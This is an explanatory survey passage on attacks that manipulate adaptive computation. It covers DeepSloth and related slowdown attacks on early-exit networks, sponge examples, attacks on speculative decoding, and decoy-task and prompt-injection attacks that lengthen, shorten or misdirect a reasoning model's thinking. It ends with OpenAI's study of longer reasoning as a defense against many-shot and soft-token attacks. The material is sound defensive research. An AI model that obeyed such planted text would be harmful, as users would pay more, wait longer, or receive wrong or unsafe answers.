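# Attacks on adaptive computation and extended reasoning

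## Adaptive computation and the ways to attack it

Adaptive computation is any design in which the amount of computation depends on the input. A conventional image classifier does the same arithmetic for a clean picture of a cat as for a blurred street at night. This wastes computation because most inputs are easy, so designers build systems that stop early on the easy ones and continue on the rest. These systems use the input to decide when to stop, so anyone who controls part of the input can try to influence that decision. Such attacks matter for security as well as electricity costs. OpenAI has argued, from a study of its o1 model, that longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack, but that argument is weaker if the attacker can influence how the model uses its reasoning.

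The early-exit network is the older of the two main forms of adaptive computation. A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and an early-exit network has small classifiers attached to some of the intermediate ones. Each classifier produces a probability for every possible label. If the highest probability passes a set threshold (0.9, say), the network outputs that label and skips the remaining layers. Suppose a ten-layer network has one exit after layer three, and 80% of images exit there. The network then runs an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 layers per image, less than half of the full ten. An attacker who keeps the highest probability below the threshold for every image eliminates this saving, but can't make the network run more than ten layers per image.

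Chains of thought can add much more computation. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each token (a word or piece of a word) in those steps requires another pass through the network. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Users of OpenAI's interface do not see the tokens but pay for them at the output rate.

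Extended reasoning can improve accuracy on hard problems but waste tokens on easier ones. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, with its thinking mode on and off. On competition mathematics (AIME 2025), thinking raised accuracy from 53.3% to 70.0%. On the easier MATH500 set, the model used 9,100 tokens per problem with thinking and 1,700 without, and thinking slightly lowered accuracy, from 86.8% to 85.0%. When the model first judged each problem's difficulty, it sent about 60% of MATH500 problems to the no-thinking mode, and average use fell to 6,200 tokens with no loss of accuracy. Such savings are the reason to use adaptive computation, but the routing step is a weak point because it reads text that an attacker may have written.

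### How users set the effort

The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning the user or developer requests, which can differ a lot from the number of tokens the model writes. Ning and colleagues sort the controls on this budget into three kinds. An on/off switch selects either a chain of thought or a direct answer, as in Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5. Effort levels offer a few settings, such as low, medium and high, as in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. A numeric limit specifies a maximum number of reasoning tokens, as in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B.

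As of late 2026, most leading commercial models use effort levels. The settings below come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Effort* and Google's *Gemini thinking*.

| Model | Effort levels | Default | Can the user turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | the same five, plus none | medium | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | No |
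| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, up to high effort |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium | No such level |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, also has five levels and no "none" setting. Google and Anthropic have been phasing out numeric limits. Google Cloud documents a token budget for Gemini 2.5 and earlier models, while Gemini 3 uses levels. AWS, which resells Claude, lists Anthropic's numeric budget as deprecated on Claude Opus 4.6 and unsupported on Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that sets a numeric budget on Fable 5.2 returns an error. Some open-weight models no longer have an on/off switch for reasoning either. The hosting company Tinfoil lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as always reasoning.

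Users now request a level of effort instead of setting the number. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance", and the model decides for each message whether to think and for how long. OpenAI and Google describe the same behavior within their own levels. So choosing "medium" influences how long the model tends to think, but the actual length still depends on the text it receives.

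Anthropic tells developers that a sentence in the prompt can also make Claude think more or less on a given turn. The effect varies by model. A line asking for a direct answer usually works on Fable 5.1, but Anthropic reports that in its own tests, at medium effort or above, such a line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking. Those tests covered instructions from developers, so they don't show how Fable 5.2 responds to text planted by a stranger. Still, both the developer's instruction and the attack reach the model as text in its context.

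The only firm control is a cap on total output, which covers both reasoning and the answer. OpenAI and Google both warn that if the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the user may get no visible answer and still be charged for the tokens. A high cap does little to limit the cost of a single bad request. Claude Fable 5.2 can write up to 128,000 output tokens per request at $40 per million, so the output from one request can cost $5.12, compared with about 1.4 cents for a short reply of 350 tokens.

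### Overthinking without an attacker

Reasoning models waste tokens even when no one is attacking them. A model asked for the sum of two small numbers may compute the answer, check it, try another method and check again. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) define overthinking as extra reasoning tokens that don't improve performance. They measure it by taking the questions a model answers correctly with thinking off and calculating how much longer its output is with thinking on. Across 14 models and six datasets of simple questions, models took five to twenty times as long with thinking on, with little or no improvement.

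For Qwen3-235B, the largest model they tested, extended reasoning was worthwhile on problems of medium difficulty but mostly wasted on the easiest and hardest ones. On the easiest school arithmetic, thinking raised accuracy from 97.4% to 100% and average length from 47 words to 320. On harder word problems (the GSM8K set), it raised accuracy from 74.8% to 91.5% and made responses almost nine times as long. On the hardest date calculations, the model wrote more than 3,300 words per question and still got over half of them wrong. The researchers also broke the reasoning into separate steps and found that the model often reached the right answer early, then kept exploring alternatives.

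These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well waste less. The habit had not disappeared by 2026, though. In the HRBench tests, Kimi-K2.5, a model with over a trillion parameters, averaged 73.9% across five benchmarks with thinking on and 72.3% with it off, for 8,900 tokens against 2,400. (The "off" mode is not free of reasoning either, since a model can work through steps in its visible answer.)

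An attacker can amplify a model's existing tendency to overthink. This tendency also complicates measurement, because a long chain of thought does not prove that anyone has interfered.

### Manipulations and harms

An attacker can manipulate adaptive computation in three ways. A slowdown attack aims to make the system compute too much. A think-less attack makes a reasoning model compute too little by getting it to skip or shorten its chain of thought. An attacker can also misdirect the computation, so that the system spends tokens on a problem other than the user's, regardless of how many it uses in total. These categories overlap. A decoy task, a harmless but laborious puzzle planted to absorb reasoning tokens, both misdirects the reasoning and lengthens it. Nerd sniping, which draws a model into long and unproductive reasoning, can do the same.

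These attacks can cause three kinds of harm: added cost or delay, wrong answers, and unsafe answers. The cost or delay affects both the user, who pays and waits, and the provider, whose machines are kept busy. An unsafe answer is one where the model gives help or takes an action that its training should have ruled out.

Too much computation and too little do not always match up with higher costs and mistakes respectively, even in an ordinary case. Suppose someone asks an assistant to read a recipe page and say whether the dish is safe for a guest with a peanut allergy. The page lists satay paste, which contains peanuts, and whoever runs the page has tampered with it.

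- A planted puzzle makes the model write twenty times as many tokens, after which it correctly warns about the satay. The harm is a bill and a wait.
- The same puzzle fills the context with so much irrelevant work that the model loses track of the ingredients and approves the dish. Same manipulation, much worse harm.
- Text on the page gets the model to answer at once, and it misses the satay. The answer is wrong, and it was cheap. Had the recipe listed plain peanuts in its first line, the hurried answer would probably have been right, and the manipulation would have harmed nobody.
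- The model reasons for its usual length, but about the calorie count. The cost looks normal and the allergy question gets a careless reply.
- The page also asks for the guest's medical details. The model passes them on, either because it never stopped to consider where the request came from or because a long distraction had pushed that consideration aside. The result is unsafe in both cases, once from too little reasoning and once from too much.

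So token counts can't establish whether an attack did damage. Even if an experiment shows a large slowdown, researchers have to measure any drop in accuracy or safety separately.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of excess computation. "Overthinking" is output that stays on the task and would stop by itself, while "unbounded drift" is output that strays from the task or can no longer stop by itself, typically because it is repeating in a loop. Drift is more dangerous for a provider because only an outside limit ends it.

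### Access, routes and measures

How an attacker builds such an input depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and internal values and can calculate which small change to the input would raise (or lower) the computation most. With black-box access, which is normal for commercial models, the attacker can only send inputs and see what comes back. They can still measure the effect of each attempt on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because the interfaces report how many reasoning tokens each request used even when the reasoning is hidden. An attacker can also develop an input on an open-weight model and try it on a closed one.

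Attacks differ in how they reach the victim as well as in how much access to the model they require. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person typing, and the input gets the model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent, and the attacker plants instructions in a page, file or image that the model reads while serving that user, as with the recipe. Indirect injection matters more as models do more of their work on other people's text. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in the files it reads, and strongly recommends that developers audit those files. An attacker using a decoy task doesn't need to plant instructions, only a puzzle that looks relevant.

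Researchers usually measure jailbreaks and injections by attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. This rate means little unless we know what counts as an attempt. If a single try works 30% of the time and tries are independent, an attacker allowed ten tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

Two common measures of slowdown attacks are easy to confuse. The slowdown factor is the computation under attack divided by the computation on the same request without the attack. The output-to-input ratio is the number of tokens the model generates divided by the number the attacker supplies. Suppose a model normally generates 500 tokens to answer a user's question about a web page. An attacker adds a 200-token puzzle to the page, and the model now generates 10,000 tokens. The slowdown factor is 10,000 / 500 = 20, and the output-to-input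 ratio is 10,000 / 200 = 50.

Suppose the user instead asks a harder question that normally takes 5,000 tokens, and the puzzle again adds 9,500, for a total of 14,500. The slowdown factor falls to 2.9 while the output-to-input ratio rises to 72.5, even though the attack added the same number of tokens. The two measures are not interchangeable, because the slowdown factor describes the effect on the victim and the output-to-input ratio describes the attacker's leverage. The slowdown factor is largest on trivial questions, and it is smaller for a model that already overthinks because that model's normal use is high.

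### Where the attacks came from

The idea is older than deep learning. In computer security, an algorithmic complexity attack gives a program inputs that make a normally fast algorithm slow. The textbook target is the hash table, which stores each item in a slot calculated from the item's name, so that finding an item takes about one step. If an attacker chooses 10,000 names that all land in the same slot, the program may have to compare each new name with every earlier one. Storing them all then takes about 50 million steps instead of about 10,000, so one modest request can tie up a server.

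In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to increase the energy and time a neural network uses. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarizes the two effects they exploited. First, many networks set a neuron's output to zero when the sum of its inputs is negative, and some hardware saves energy by skipping zeros; a sponge image leaves fewer zeros to skip. Second, two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation, especially in language models. The attack raised energy use and delay roughly thirtyfold in white-box tests on language models, and one input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds, according to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026).

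*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes the attackers' two methods for vision models. One follows the model's gradients and needs full access to the model. The other evolves a pool of random images, keeps those that take the most computation to process, and needs only queries. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) points out that the query method slows down as the attack improves, because the target takes longer to respond. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, later tampered with training so that the finished model used excessive computation on every input.

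These numbers, including the thirtyfold figure, can't be used to predict anything about GPT-6 Astra, which has little in common with the networks of 2020. But later attacks fairly clearly built on this work. The survey by Zhang and colleagues traces attacks on translation models in which tiny changes to a sentence delayed the token that ends the output, so the model kept writing toward its length limit. With sponge images, the network instead ran the same layers as before and lost only the hardware's shortcut. DeepSloth, an attack from the same period, targeted the early-exit decision itself.

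## The DeepSloth attack on early-exit image classifiers

DeepSloth is an attack that adds a faint pattern to an image so that an early-exit network runs almost all of its layers. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) tested it on two standard collections of small images: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cat, truck and bird, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. They used four networks. Three were ordinary image classifiers (VGG-16, MobileNet and ResNet-56), to which they added 14, 14 and 27 exits by attaching a small internal classifier to each block of layers. The fourth, MSDNet, was designed with early exits, and their version had six. Early exits save a lot of computation on normal images. In VGG-16, for example, the first exit alone classifies 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

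### Stopping rules and efficacy

Ideally, an early-exit network would stop at the first exit that gives the right label. Nobody knows the right label for a new image, so designers use a rule based on how decisive an exit's output is. One such rule, the confidence rule, is the probability threshold from the previous section. Another, the entropy rule, stops the network when the entropy of the output falls below a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread and is given by −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of class j. MSDNet uses the entropy rule, and the other three networks use the confidence rule.

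Suppose there are ten classes, and an exit gives "cat" a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine classes 0.01. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the network stops and outputs "cat". The entropy is 0.72 bits, so a network with an entropy limit of 1 bit would stop as well. If the exit instead gives every class a probability of 0.1, the highest probability is as low as it can be with ten classes, and the entropy is as high as it can be, at log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The network then continues under either rule. Changing the thresholds doesn't help, because a threshold loose enough to accept a uniform prediction would accept every prediction.

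Looser thresholds save more computation but reduce accuracy. Hong and colleagues chose the thresholds that saved the most computation while keeping accuracy within 5% of the network's best, then repeated the tests with a 15% limit. The results below use the 5% limit.

The DeepSloth paper compares networks with different numbers of exits using a measure called efficacy. Efficacy is the area under a curve that shows, for each fraction of the network's full computation, the share of test images that have exited by that point. It is close to 1 if most images exit very early, and 0 if none exit early.

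In the ten-layer network from the previous section, 80% of images exit after layer three. The curve stays at zero up to 30% of the full cost, then at 0.8 until the end, so the area under it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The network ran 4.4 layers per image on average, which also gives a saving of 56%. The area under a stepped curve like this one always equals the average saving. Hong and colleagues estimated the area by drawing straight lines between points, so their efficacy scores equal the saving only approximately.

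### The attack objective

DeepSloth searches for the small change to an image that brings every early exit as close as possible to a uniform prediction. Formally, the attacker looks for the perturbation v that minimizes

Σᵢ L(Fᵢ(x + v), u), subject to |vⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j.

Here x is the original image, and Fᵢ(x + v) is the list of probabilities that exit i produces for the altered image. The target u is the uniform distribution, which gives each of m classes a probability of 1/m. L is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a prediction fits a target. In the ten-class example, the loss against the uniform target is 4.15 for the confident "cat" prediction and 2.30, the minimum, for the uniform prediction.

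The sum covers all the early exits because the network stops at the first one that gives a confident prediction. If the attacker flattened the output of exit one and ignored exit two, the network would stop at exit two and still skip most of its layers.

The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. Hong and colleagues set it to 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), with 30 steps per image. At each step, the attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the total loss, moves every pixel by 0.002 in the direction that lowers the loss, and reduces any total change larger than ε back to ε. These calculations require white-box access.

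### Why ordinary attacks don't slow the network

PGD is also a standard method for making classifiers give wrong answers, in which case the attacker pushes the output away from the correct label instead of toward a uniform distribution. Hong and colleagues first tried these attacks on their early-exit networks and found that they usually made the networks faster.

A standard PGD attack targets only the final output. It leaves the first few layers' representation of the image mostly intact, so the early exits still work. An averaged version of PGD, which other researchers had designed for early-exit networks, attacks all the exits. But it is designed to cause errors, and a wrong answer can still pass the 0.9 threshold, as when an exit gives "dog" a probability of 0.91 for a picture of a cat. On VGG-16, averaged PGD cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10% and raised efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85. On ResNet-56,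 it cut accuracy to 1% and raised efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82.

DeepSloth reduced VGG-16's efficacy to 0.01. If we treat efficacy as the share of computation saved, the network went from using about 23% of its full computation per image to about 99%, a roughly 4.3-fold increase. Averaged PGD instead lowered computation to about 15%.

The researchers also plotted the networks' internal representations of dog pictures. In the middle layers, the PGD attacks moved the representations far from the originals, which is consistent with the networks making confident mistakes. DeepSloth left them closer to the originals while lowering the exits' confidence.

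### Accuracy and reusable perturbations

The table gives efficacy and then accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three forms of the attack. The standard form computes a separate perturbation for each image. The universal form uses one perturbation for all images, and the class-universal form uses one for all images of a given class. The class-universal results are averages over the ten classes.

| Network | No attack | DeepSloth | Universal | Class-universal |
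|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | 0.89 / 85% | 0.06 / 17% | 0.85 / 65% | 0.82 / 32% |
| VGG-16 | 0.77 / 88% | 0.01 / 13% | 0.62 / 65% | 0.47 / 35% |
| MobileNet | 0.83 / 87% | 0.01 / 12% | 0.73 / 61% | 0.60 / 30% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.52 / 87% | 0.00 / 19% | 0.35 / 63% | 0.23 / 33% |

The standard attack severely reduces accuracy as well as speed, although its objective doesn't include accuracy. An operator would probably notice a classifier that was wrong 87% of the time, so the researchers also built a version with a slightly uneven target that favors the correct label. In the ten-class example, such a target might give "cat" 0.19 and every other class 0.09. This is far too flat to trigger an early exit, but "cat" still ranks first. With this version, VGG-16 kept 81% accuracy and its efficacy was 0.02. A cloud provider would then pay for almost the full computation on every image, while its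 customers would get mostly correct answers and have little reason to complain. Favoring a wrong label instead reduced accuracy to 4%, with an efficacy of 0.01.

The standard attack is inefficient if the attacker only wants to waste the victim's computation, because it uses more than thirty times as much computation as it wastes. Each of its 30 steps requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, while the victim performs less than one extra forward pass in total.

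Reusable perturbations avoid most of this computation. The universal pattern took two seconds to compute from 250 training images, and an attacker can add it to any number of pictures. But it is much weaker. It barely changed MSDNet's efficacy and lowered VGG-16's by about a fifth. Random noise of the same strength lowered efficacy by at most about 3%, so the pattern has some effect of its own. Part of its weakness may be that a single pattern can't make every class ambiguous. The universal pattern pushed images toward a few classes, and the share labeled "bird" rose from about 10% to 17%. Patterns made for a single class worked better on all four networks.

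### Transfer and layer-skipping networks

On CIFAR-10, perturbations computed on a substitute network transferred only partly to the victim's network. Perturbations from MSDNet reduced VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but those from VGG-16 reduced MSDNet's only from 0.89 to 0.87. When both networks were VGG-16s, a substitute trained on a tenth of the victim's data reduced efficacy to 0.66, and one trained on half of it reduced efficacy to 0.45. A VGG-16 substitute trained on a related dataset with 100 classes, without any of the victim's data, still reduced efficacy to 0.63.

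The last transfer test used SkipNet, which has small gates instead of internal classifiers. Each gate uses the output of one block of layers to determine whether the network runs or skips the next block. SkipNet skipped about 50% of its computation on normal CIFAR-10 images but about 32% on DeepSloth images from MSDNet, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 37%. It therefore did about 1.4 times as much computation, even though the attack had never targeted a gate. Hong and colleagues suggest that the two designs may share a weakness. Another possibility is that the gates were working as intended, by running more blocks when an image is hard to classify.

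Attacking the gates directly is far more effective than transferring DeepSloth's images. Earlier in 2020, Haque and colleagues published ILFO, a white-box attack on networks that adapt their depth. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) describes it as the earliest availability attack on input-adaptive networks. ILFO estimates the energy an image will use from the network's intermediate outputs, and perturbs the image to activate as many layers as possible. The usual measure for these attacks is recovery, the share of the saved computation that the attack forces the network to perform. DeepSloth's transferred images recovered 36% of SkipNet's savings on CIFAR-10 (18 of 50 percentage points).

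*GradMDM* (2023) reports that on ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, ILFO recovered an average of 81.4% on SkipNet, 91.1% on a network called SACT, and 49.6% on a more efficient SkipNet trained with reinforcement learning. The newer attack, also called GradMDM, came close to 100% on the first two. EREBA, a 2022 attack that Gu and colleagues describe, doesn't need white-box access. It first learns to predict how much energy each input will use, then searches for inputs that use a lot of energy.

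### Sending images from a device to the cloud

DeepSloth is more practical when one extra step adds substantial delay for the victim. Small devices such as cameras and health sensors often can't run a whole network, so engineers split an early-exit network between the device and a cloud server. The device runs the layers up to the first exit and returns that exit's prediction if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, it sends the image to the server, which runs the remaining layers. Hong and colleagues split MSDNet this way and estimated the round trip to a nearby Amazon server at about 11 ms.

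The average network delay is the share of images sent to the cloud multiplied by 11 ms. The attacker only has to flatten the first exit's output probabilities, and doing so takes about 2 ms per image on a data-center GPU.

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images sent to the cloud, no attack | 5% | 67% |
| Images sent to the cloud, under attack | 96% | 99.97% |
| Average delay, no attack | 0.55 ms | 7.4 ms |
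| Average delay, under attack | 10.6 ms | 11.0 ms |
| Added delay | 10.0 ms | 3.6 ms |
| Added delay divided by attacker's 2 ms | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Delay under attack divided by normal delay | 19 | 1.5 |

Hong and colleagues claim that the attack amplifies delay by 1.5 to 5 times. Gu and colleagues point out that this range compares the victim's added delay with the attacker's 2 ms, not with the victim's normal delay. The victim's total delay grows by a factor of about 19 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet. The factor is smaller on Tiny ImageNet because the device was already sending two-thirds of its images to the cloud, which left only a third for the attack to slow down.

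An extra 10 ms could matter for a vehicle or a medical monitor with a strict deadline, though it is unlikely to bother someone sorting holiday photos. The extra traffic to the cloud could matter more than the delay. If an operator bought enough cloud capacity for 5% of the images from a thousand cameras, an attack on all the cameras would multiply the load by 19. Rate limits can protect the server, but the researchers note that the attack would still increase the work on the device and the number of images the server has to process.

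The scenario also requires an attacker with a lot of access, who can alter images before the device classifies them. Hong and colleagues suggest compromising the camera. Someone with that much control could often do worse things than slow down a classifier, so the attack makes most sense for someone who wants the damage to go unnoticed.

### Adversarial training

The standard defense against small perturbations is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the network during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Hong and colleagues tried this with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of attack images. Without adversarial training, efficacy was 0.77 on clean images and 0.01 under DeepSloth. The table again lists efficacy, then accuracy.

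| Attack images used in training | Clean images | Under DeepSloth | Under averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.61 / 72% | 0.33 / 70% | 0.64 / 23% |
| Averaged PGD | 0.53 / 72% | 0.32 / 70% | 0.47 / 35% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 / 72% | 0.44 / 67% | 0.82 / 14% |
| DeepSloth and PGD | 0.61 / 73% | 0.33 / 70% | 0.63 / 23% |

Adversarial training largely fixed the accuracy problem, since every trained network kept at least 67% accuracy under DeepSloth, but it only partly fixed the slowdown. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from almost 90% to about 72%. Most of the trained networks exited later on clean images too, so the defender accepts a milder slowdown all the time to limit the severe one during an attack. A drop in efficacy from 0.77 to 0.61 means that the network uses about 39% of its full computation on clean images instead of 23%, or 1.7 times as much.

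Training only on DeepSloth images gave the best efficacy, both on clean images and under DeepSloth. But averaged PGD reduced that network's accuracy to 14%, barely above the undefended network's 10%. When the researchers trained on both DeepSloth and PGD images, the efficacy gain disappeared. They concluded that defenders may need a defense outside the network, such as flagging users whose images skip the early exits unusually often.

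### Filters

Filtering an image before classification can defend against DeepSloth without retraining the network. DefQ, a defense that Gu and colleagues describe, adjusts a camera's compression step to remove the frequencies that DeepSloth adds. It restored early-exit rates to 85% or more on the three types of converted network that Hong and colleagues had attacked.

That result assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. Gu and colleagues also describe tests in which the attacker optimized the perturbation to survive filtering. The target was a device that sends uncertain inputs to the cloud. The attack defeated all twelve filters tested, including JPEG compression and median filtering, and the device again sent at least 99.8% of inputs to the cloud. DefQ's designers had expected filters of this kind to withstand such an attacker.

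### Early-exit language models

Early exits also became popular for BERT, a 2018 language model that people mostly use to classify text. Words can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, so a slowdown attack on text has to replace whole words. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) introduced such an attack, called WAFFLE. It first ranks the words in a sentence by how much removing each one would make the predictions at the early exits more uniform. It then tries near-synonyms for the most important words, keeps those that preserve the sentence's meaning reasonably well, and stops once the predictions are close enough to uniform.

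The researchers tested WAFFLE against three stopping rules. DeeBERT stops when the entropy of a prediction is low, PABEE stops when several exits in a row agree, and PastFuture combines the predictions so far with an estimate of what later exits would predict. On a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, WAFFLE reduced efficacy from 0.35 to 0.10 for DeeBERT, from 0.31 to 0.06 for PABEE and from 0.50 to 0.07 for PastFuture. The more elaborate rules saved more computation on some tasks and generally lost more efficacy under attack. Requiring agreement between exits does not protect the model, because an attacker who makes all the predictions uncertain can also make them inconsistent.

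Text attacks designed to cause wrong answers had less consistent effects than similar attacks on images. On the same task, one of them lowered DeeBERT's efficacy only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.33, but lowered PastFuture's from 0.50 to 0.19. Hong and colleagues found that misclassification attacks didn't slow the image classifiers they tested, but these results show that the finding doesn't extend to every stopping rule.

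The attack again transferred unevenly between models. It kept about half of its effect when the attacker's substitute had the same architecture and stopping rule as the victim. It kept almost none when the substitute was BERT and the victim was ALBERT, a related but more compact model. Many of the altered sentences were also visibly odd, and in a sample of 100, 84 had a subject and verb that didn't match.

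Because of this oddness, Coalson and colleagues tried having ChatGPT correct the altered sentences before classification, using 50 samples from each of two tasks. On one task, the average exit fell from 11.5 to 7.5 out of 12, and accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. The grammar checker Grammarly made almost no difference. But ChatGPT is far larger than BERT, so running it on every input would take much more computation than the early exits save. Adversarial training did worse than it had on images. With PABEE's normal setting, it lowered efficacy to 0.04 even without an attack, so the defended model saved almost no computation.

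*Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (2023) presented SAME, another attack of this type. Gu and colleagues report that it slowed BERT and three related models by up to a factor of five. They also report a more successful defense, against an attack called SlowBERT. The defense was to train an early-exit BERT on sentences with about 20% of the words randomly swapped or replaced. This moved the average exit under attack from layer 11.5 back to layer 6.1–6.4, about where normal inputs exited, but reduced accuracy on normal text by 8 to 18 percentage points.

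### Where the attacks stand in 2026

Some newer early-exit language models avoid this problem because their exit point doesn't depend on the input. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) studies versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with exits at layers 15, 18 and 21 of 32. In this design, called Balcony, the exit depends on the available computing budget, so there is no confidence threshold for an attacker to manipulate by changing the text. However, the model also no longer saves computation on easy sentences.

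Other designs still let the input determine the computation. Najmuldeen and Mousavi mention Flextron and LLaMAFlex, which choose a model configuration for each input. Many large language models also divide some of their layers into "experts" and send each token to only a few. Gu and colleagues describe Misrouter, a black-box attack that overloads some experts and makes responses take two to four times as long.

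Researchers have also attacked speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model needs fewer passes when it accepts most of the draft, but the work on rejected tokens is wasted. *Speedbumps* (2026), which cites DeepSloth as earlier work, presents one method for causing rejections. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) presents another, in which the attacker adds a suffix to the prompt. On school mathematics problems, the suffix raised the average time per problem from 26 seconds to 42 without making the answers worse. Rejected tokens never appear in the output, so a cap on output length doesn't limit this waste.

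## OpenAI's study of longer reasoning as a defense in o1

Adversarial training made early-exit networks harder to slow down but less accurate on clean images. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed letting a reasoning model think for longer, a defense without that trade-off. They tested the idea on two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Against many kinds of attack, the success rate fell as the models reasoned more, often to nearly zero. The claim that reasoning time can protect a model goes back to this study. OpenAI announced it on January 22, 2025, in a post with the same title, which described the evidence as preliminary and listed several cases where extra reasoning didn't help.

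According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down both models, o1-preview in July 2025 and o1-mini in October 2025. It recommended o3 and o4-mini as replacements, and those are due to shut down before the end of 2026. The exact success rates are therefore weak evidence about current models. The study still matters because it made the general argument for reasoning as a defense and described two ways to attack that defense.

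Longer reasoning is appealing as a defense because the developer doesn't have to anticipate the attack. Adversarial training covers only the attacks that developers chose in advance, and attackers then look for others. Longer reasoning also tends to improve a model's ordinary answers, so the defense doesn't require giving up accuracy.

### Varying effort and attack strength

The researchers varied how much the defender reasoned, by requesting different levels of reasoning effort, and how much effort the attacker made. They did no adversarial training for these tasks, and outside the image tests they gave the models no special instructions about resisting attacks. Depending on the attack, they measured the attacker's effort by the length of the malicious text, the number of attempts, the number of optimization steps, or the number of instructions planted in a web page.

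For each combination of defender computation and attacker resources, the researchers sampled many answers and counted how often the attacker achieved their goal, which gives a grid of success rates. Even if success falls to zero at every fixed level of attacker resources as the defender's computation grows, a stronger attacker may still get through until the defender uses more computation. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that these models can be broken, and claim only that more reasoning makes them harder to break in a range of settings.

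### An arithmetic problem with an untrusted span

The simplest task is arithmetic. The model receives an instruction to disregard everything between two tags, then the tagged text, then a problem such as "What is 74 + 98?" The attacker can write anything between the tags except the closing tag. The correct answer is 172, and the attacker has one of three goals:

- make the model answer 42, whatever the problem;
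- make it add one to the correct answer, giving 173;
- make it multiply the correct answer by seven, giving 1,204.

The researchers used the same three goals for multiplication and for harder problems from a collection called MATH.

One of the attacks was many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the available space with examples of the behavior they want. Here the tagged span contained a long series of problems, each followed by the kind of wrong answer the attacker wanted. Language models tend to continue patterns, so more examples made the attack more successful. But for any fixed number of examples, the success rate approached zero as the model reasoned more.

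A chain of thought from one of these tests suggests why. The span the model was supposed to ignore held 22 examples that all pointed to 42, and the real problem was 66 × 53. The model wrote that the examples seemed to call for 42, worked out that they were inside that span, and then calculated 3,498. A model that answers immediately has to disregard the examples and do the multiplication without writing out any steps.

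Extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. When the attacker's goal was to make the model output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed with very little computation and succeeded more often with somewhat more, before its success rate fell toward zero. This is probably because the model has to solve the problem before it can multiply the answer by seven. The attack success rate also doesn't measure whether the model answered correctly. If the attacker's target is 1,204 and the model outputs 1,200, the attack counts as a failure even though the model's answer is still wrong.

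### Stronger attacks on the same task

The researchers also built an automated attacker that used a small reasoning model in a loop. After each failure, the attacker received feedback and tried something else, up to 25 times. On the arithmetic tasks, attacks again succeeded less often when the defender did more reasoning.

A third attack used soft tokens. A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. A soft token is a vector that the attacker sets directly, so it doesn't have to correspond to any word. The attack requires white-box access, which OpenAI's customers don't have, but it gives some idea of what a very powerful attacker could do. The researchers used gradient descent to find vectors that led the model to write its usual chain of thought and then give the attacker's answer.

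A modest number of soft tokens succeeded nearly every time when the researchers put no restriction on them, and some grew to more than 1,000 times the normal size. When the researchers capped their size at that of an average token, more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate, though enough soft tokens could still defeat the levels of reasoning tested. The defense was weakest when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy, such as making the model answer 42 to a MATH problem.

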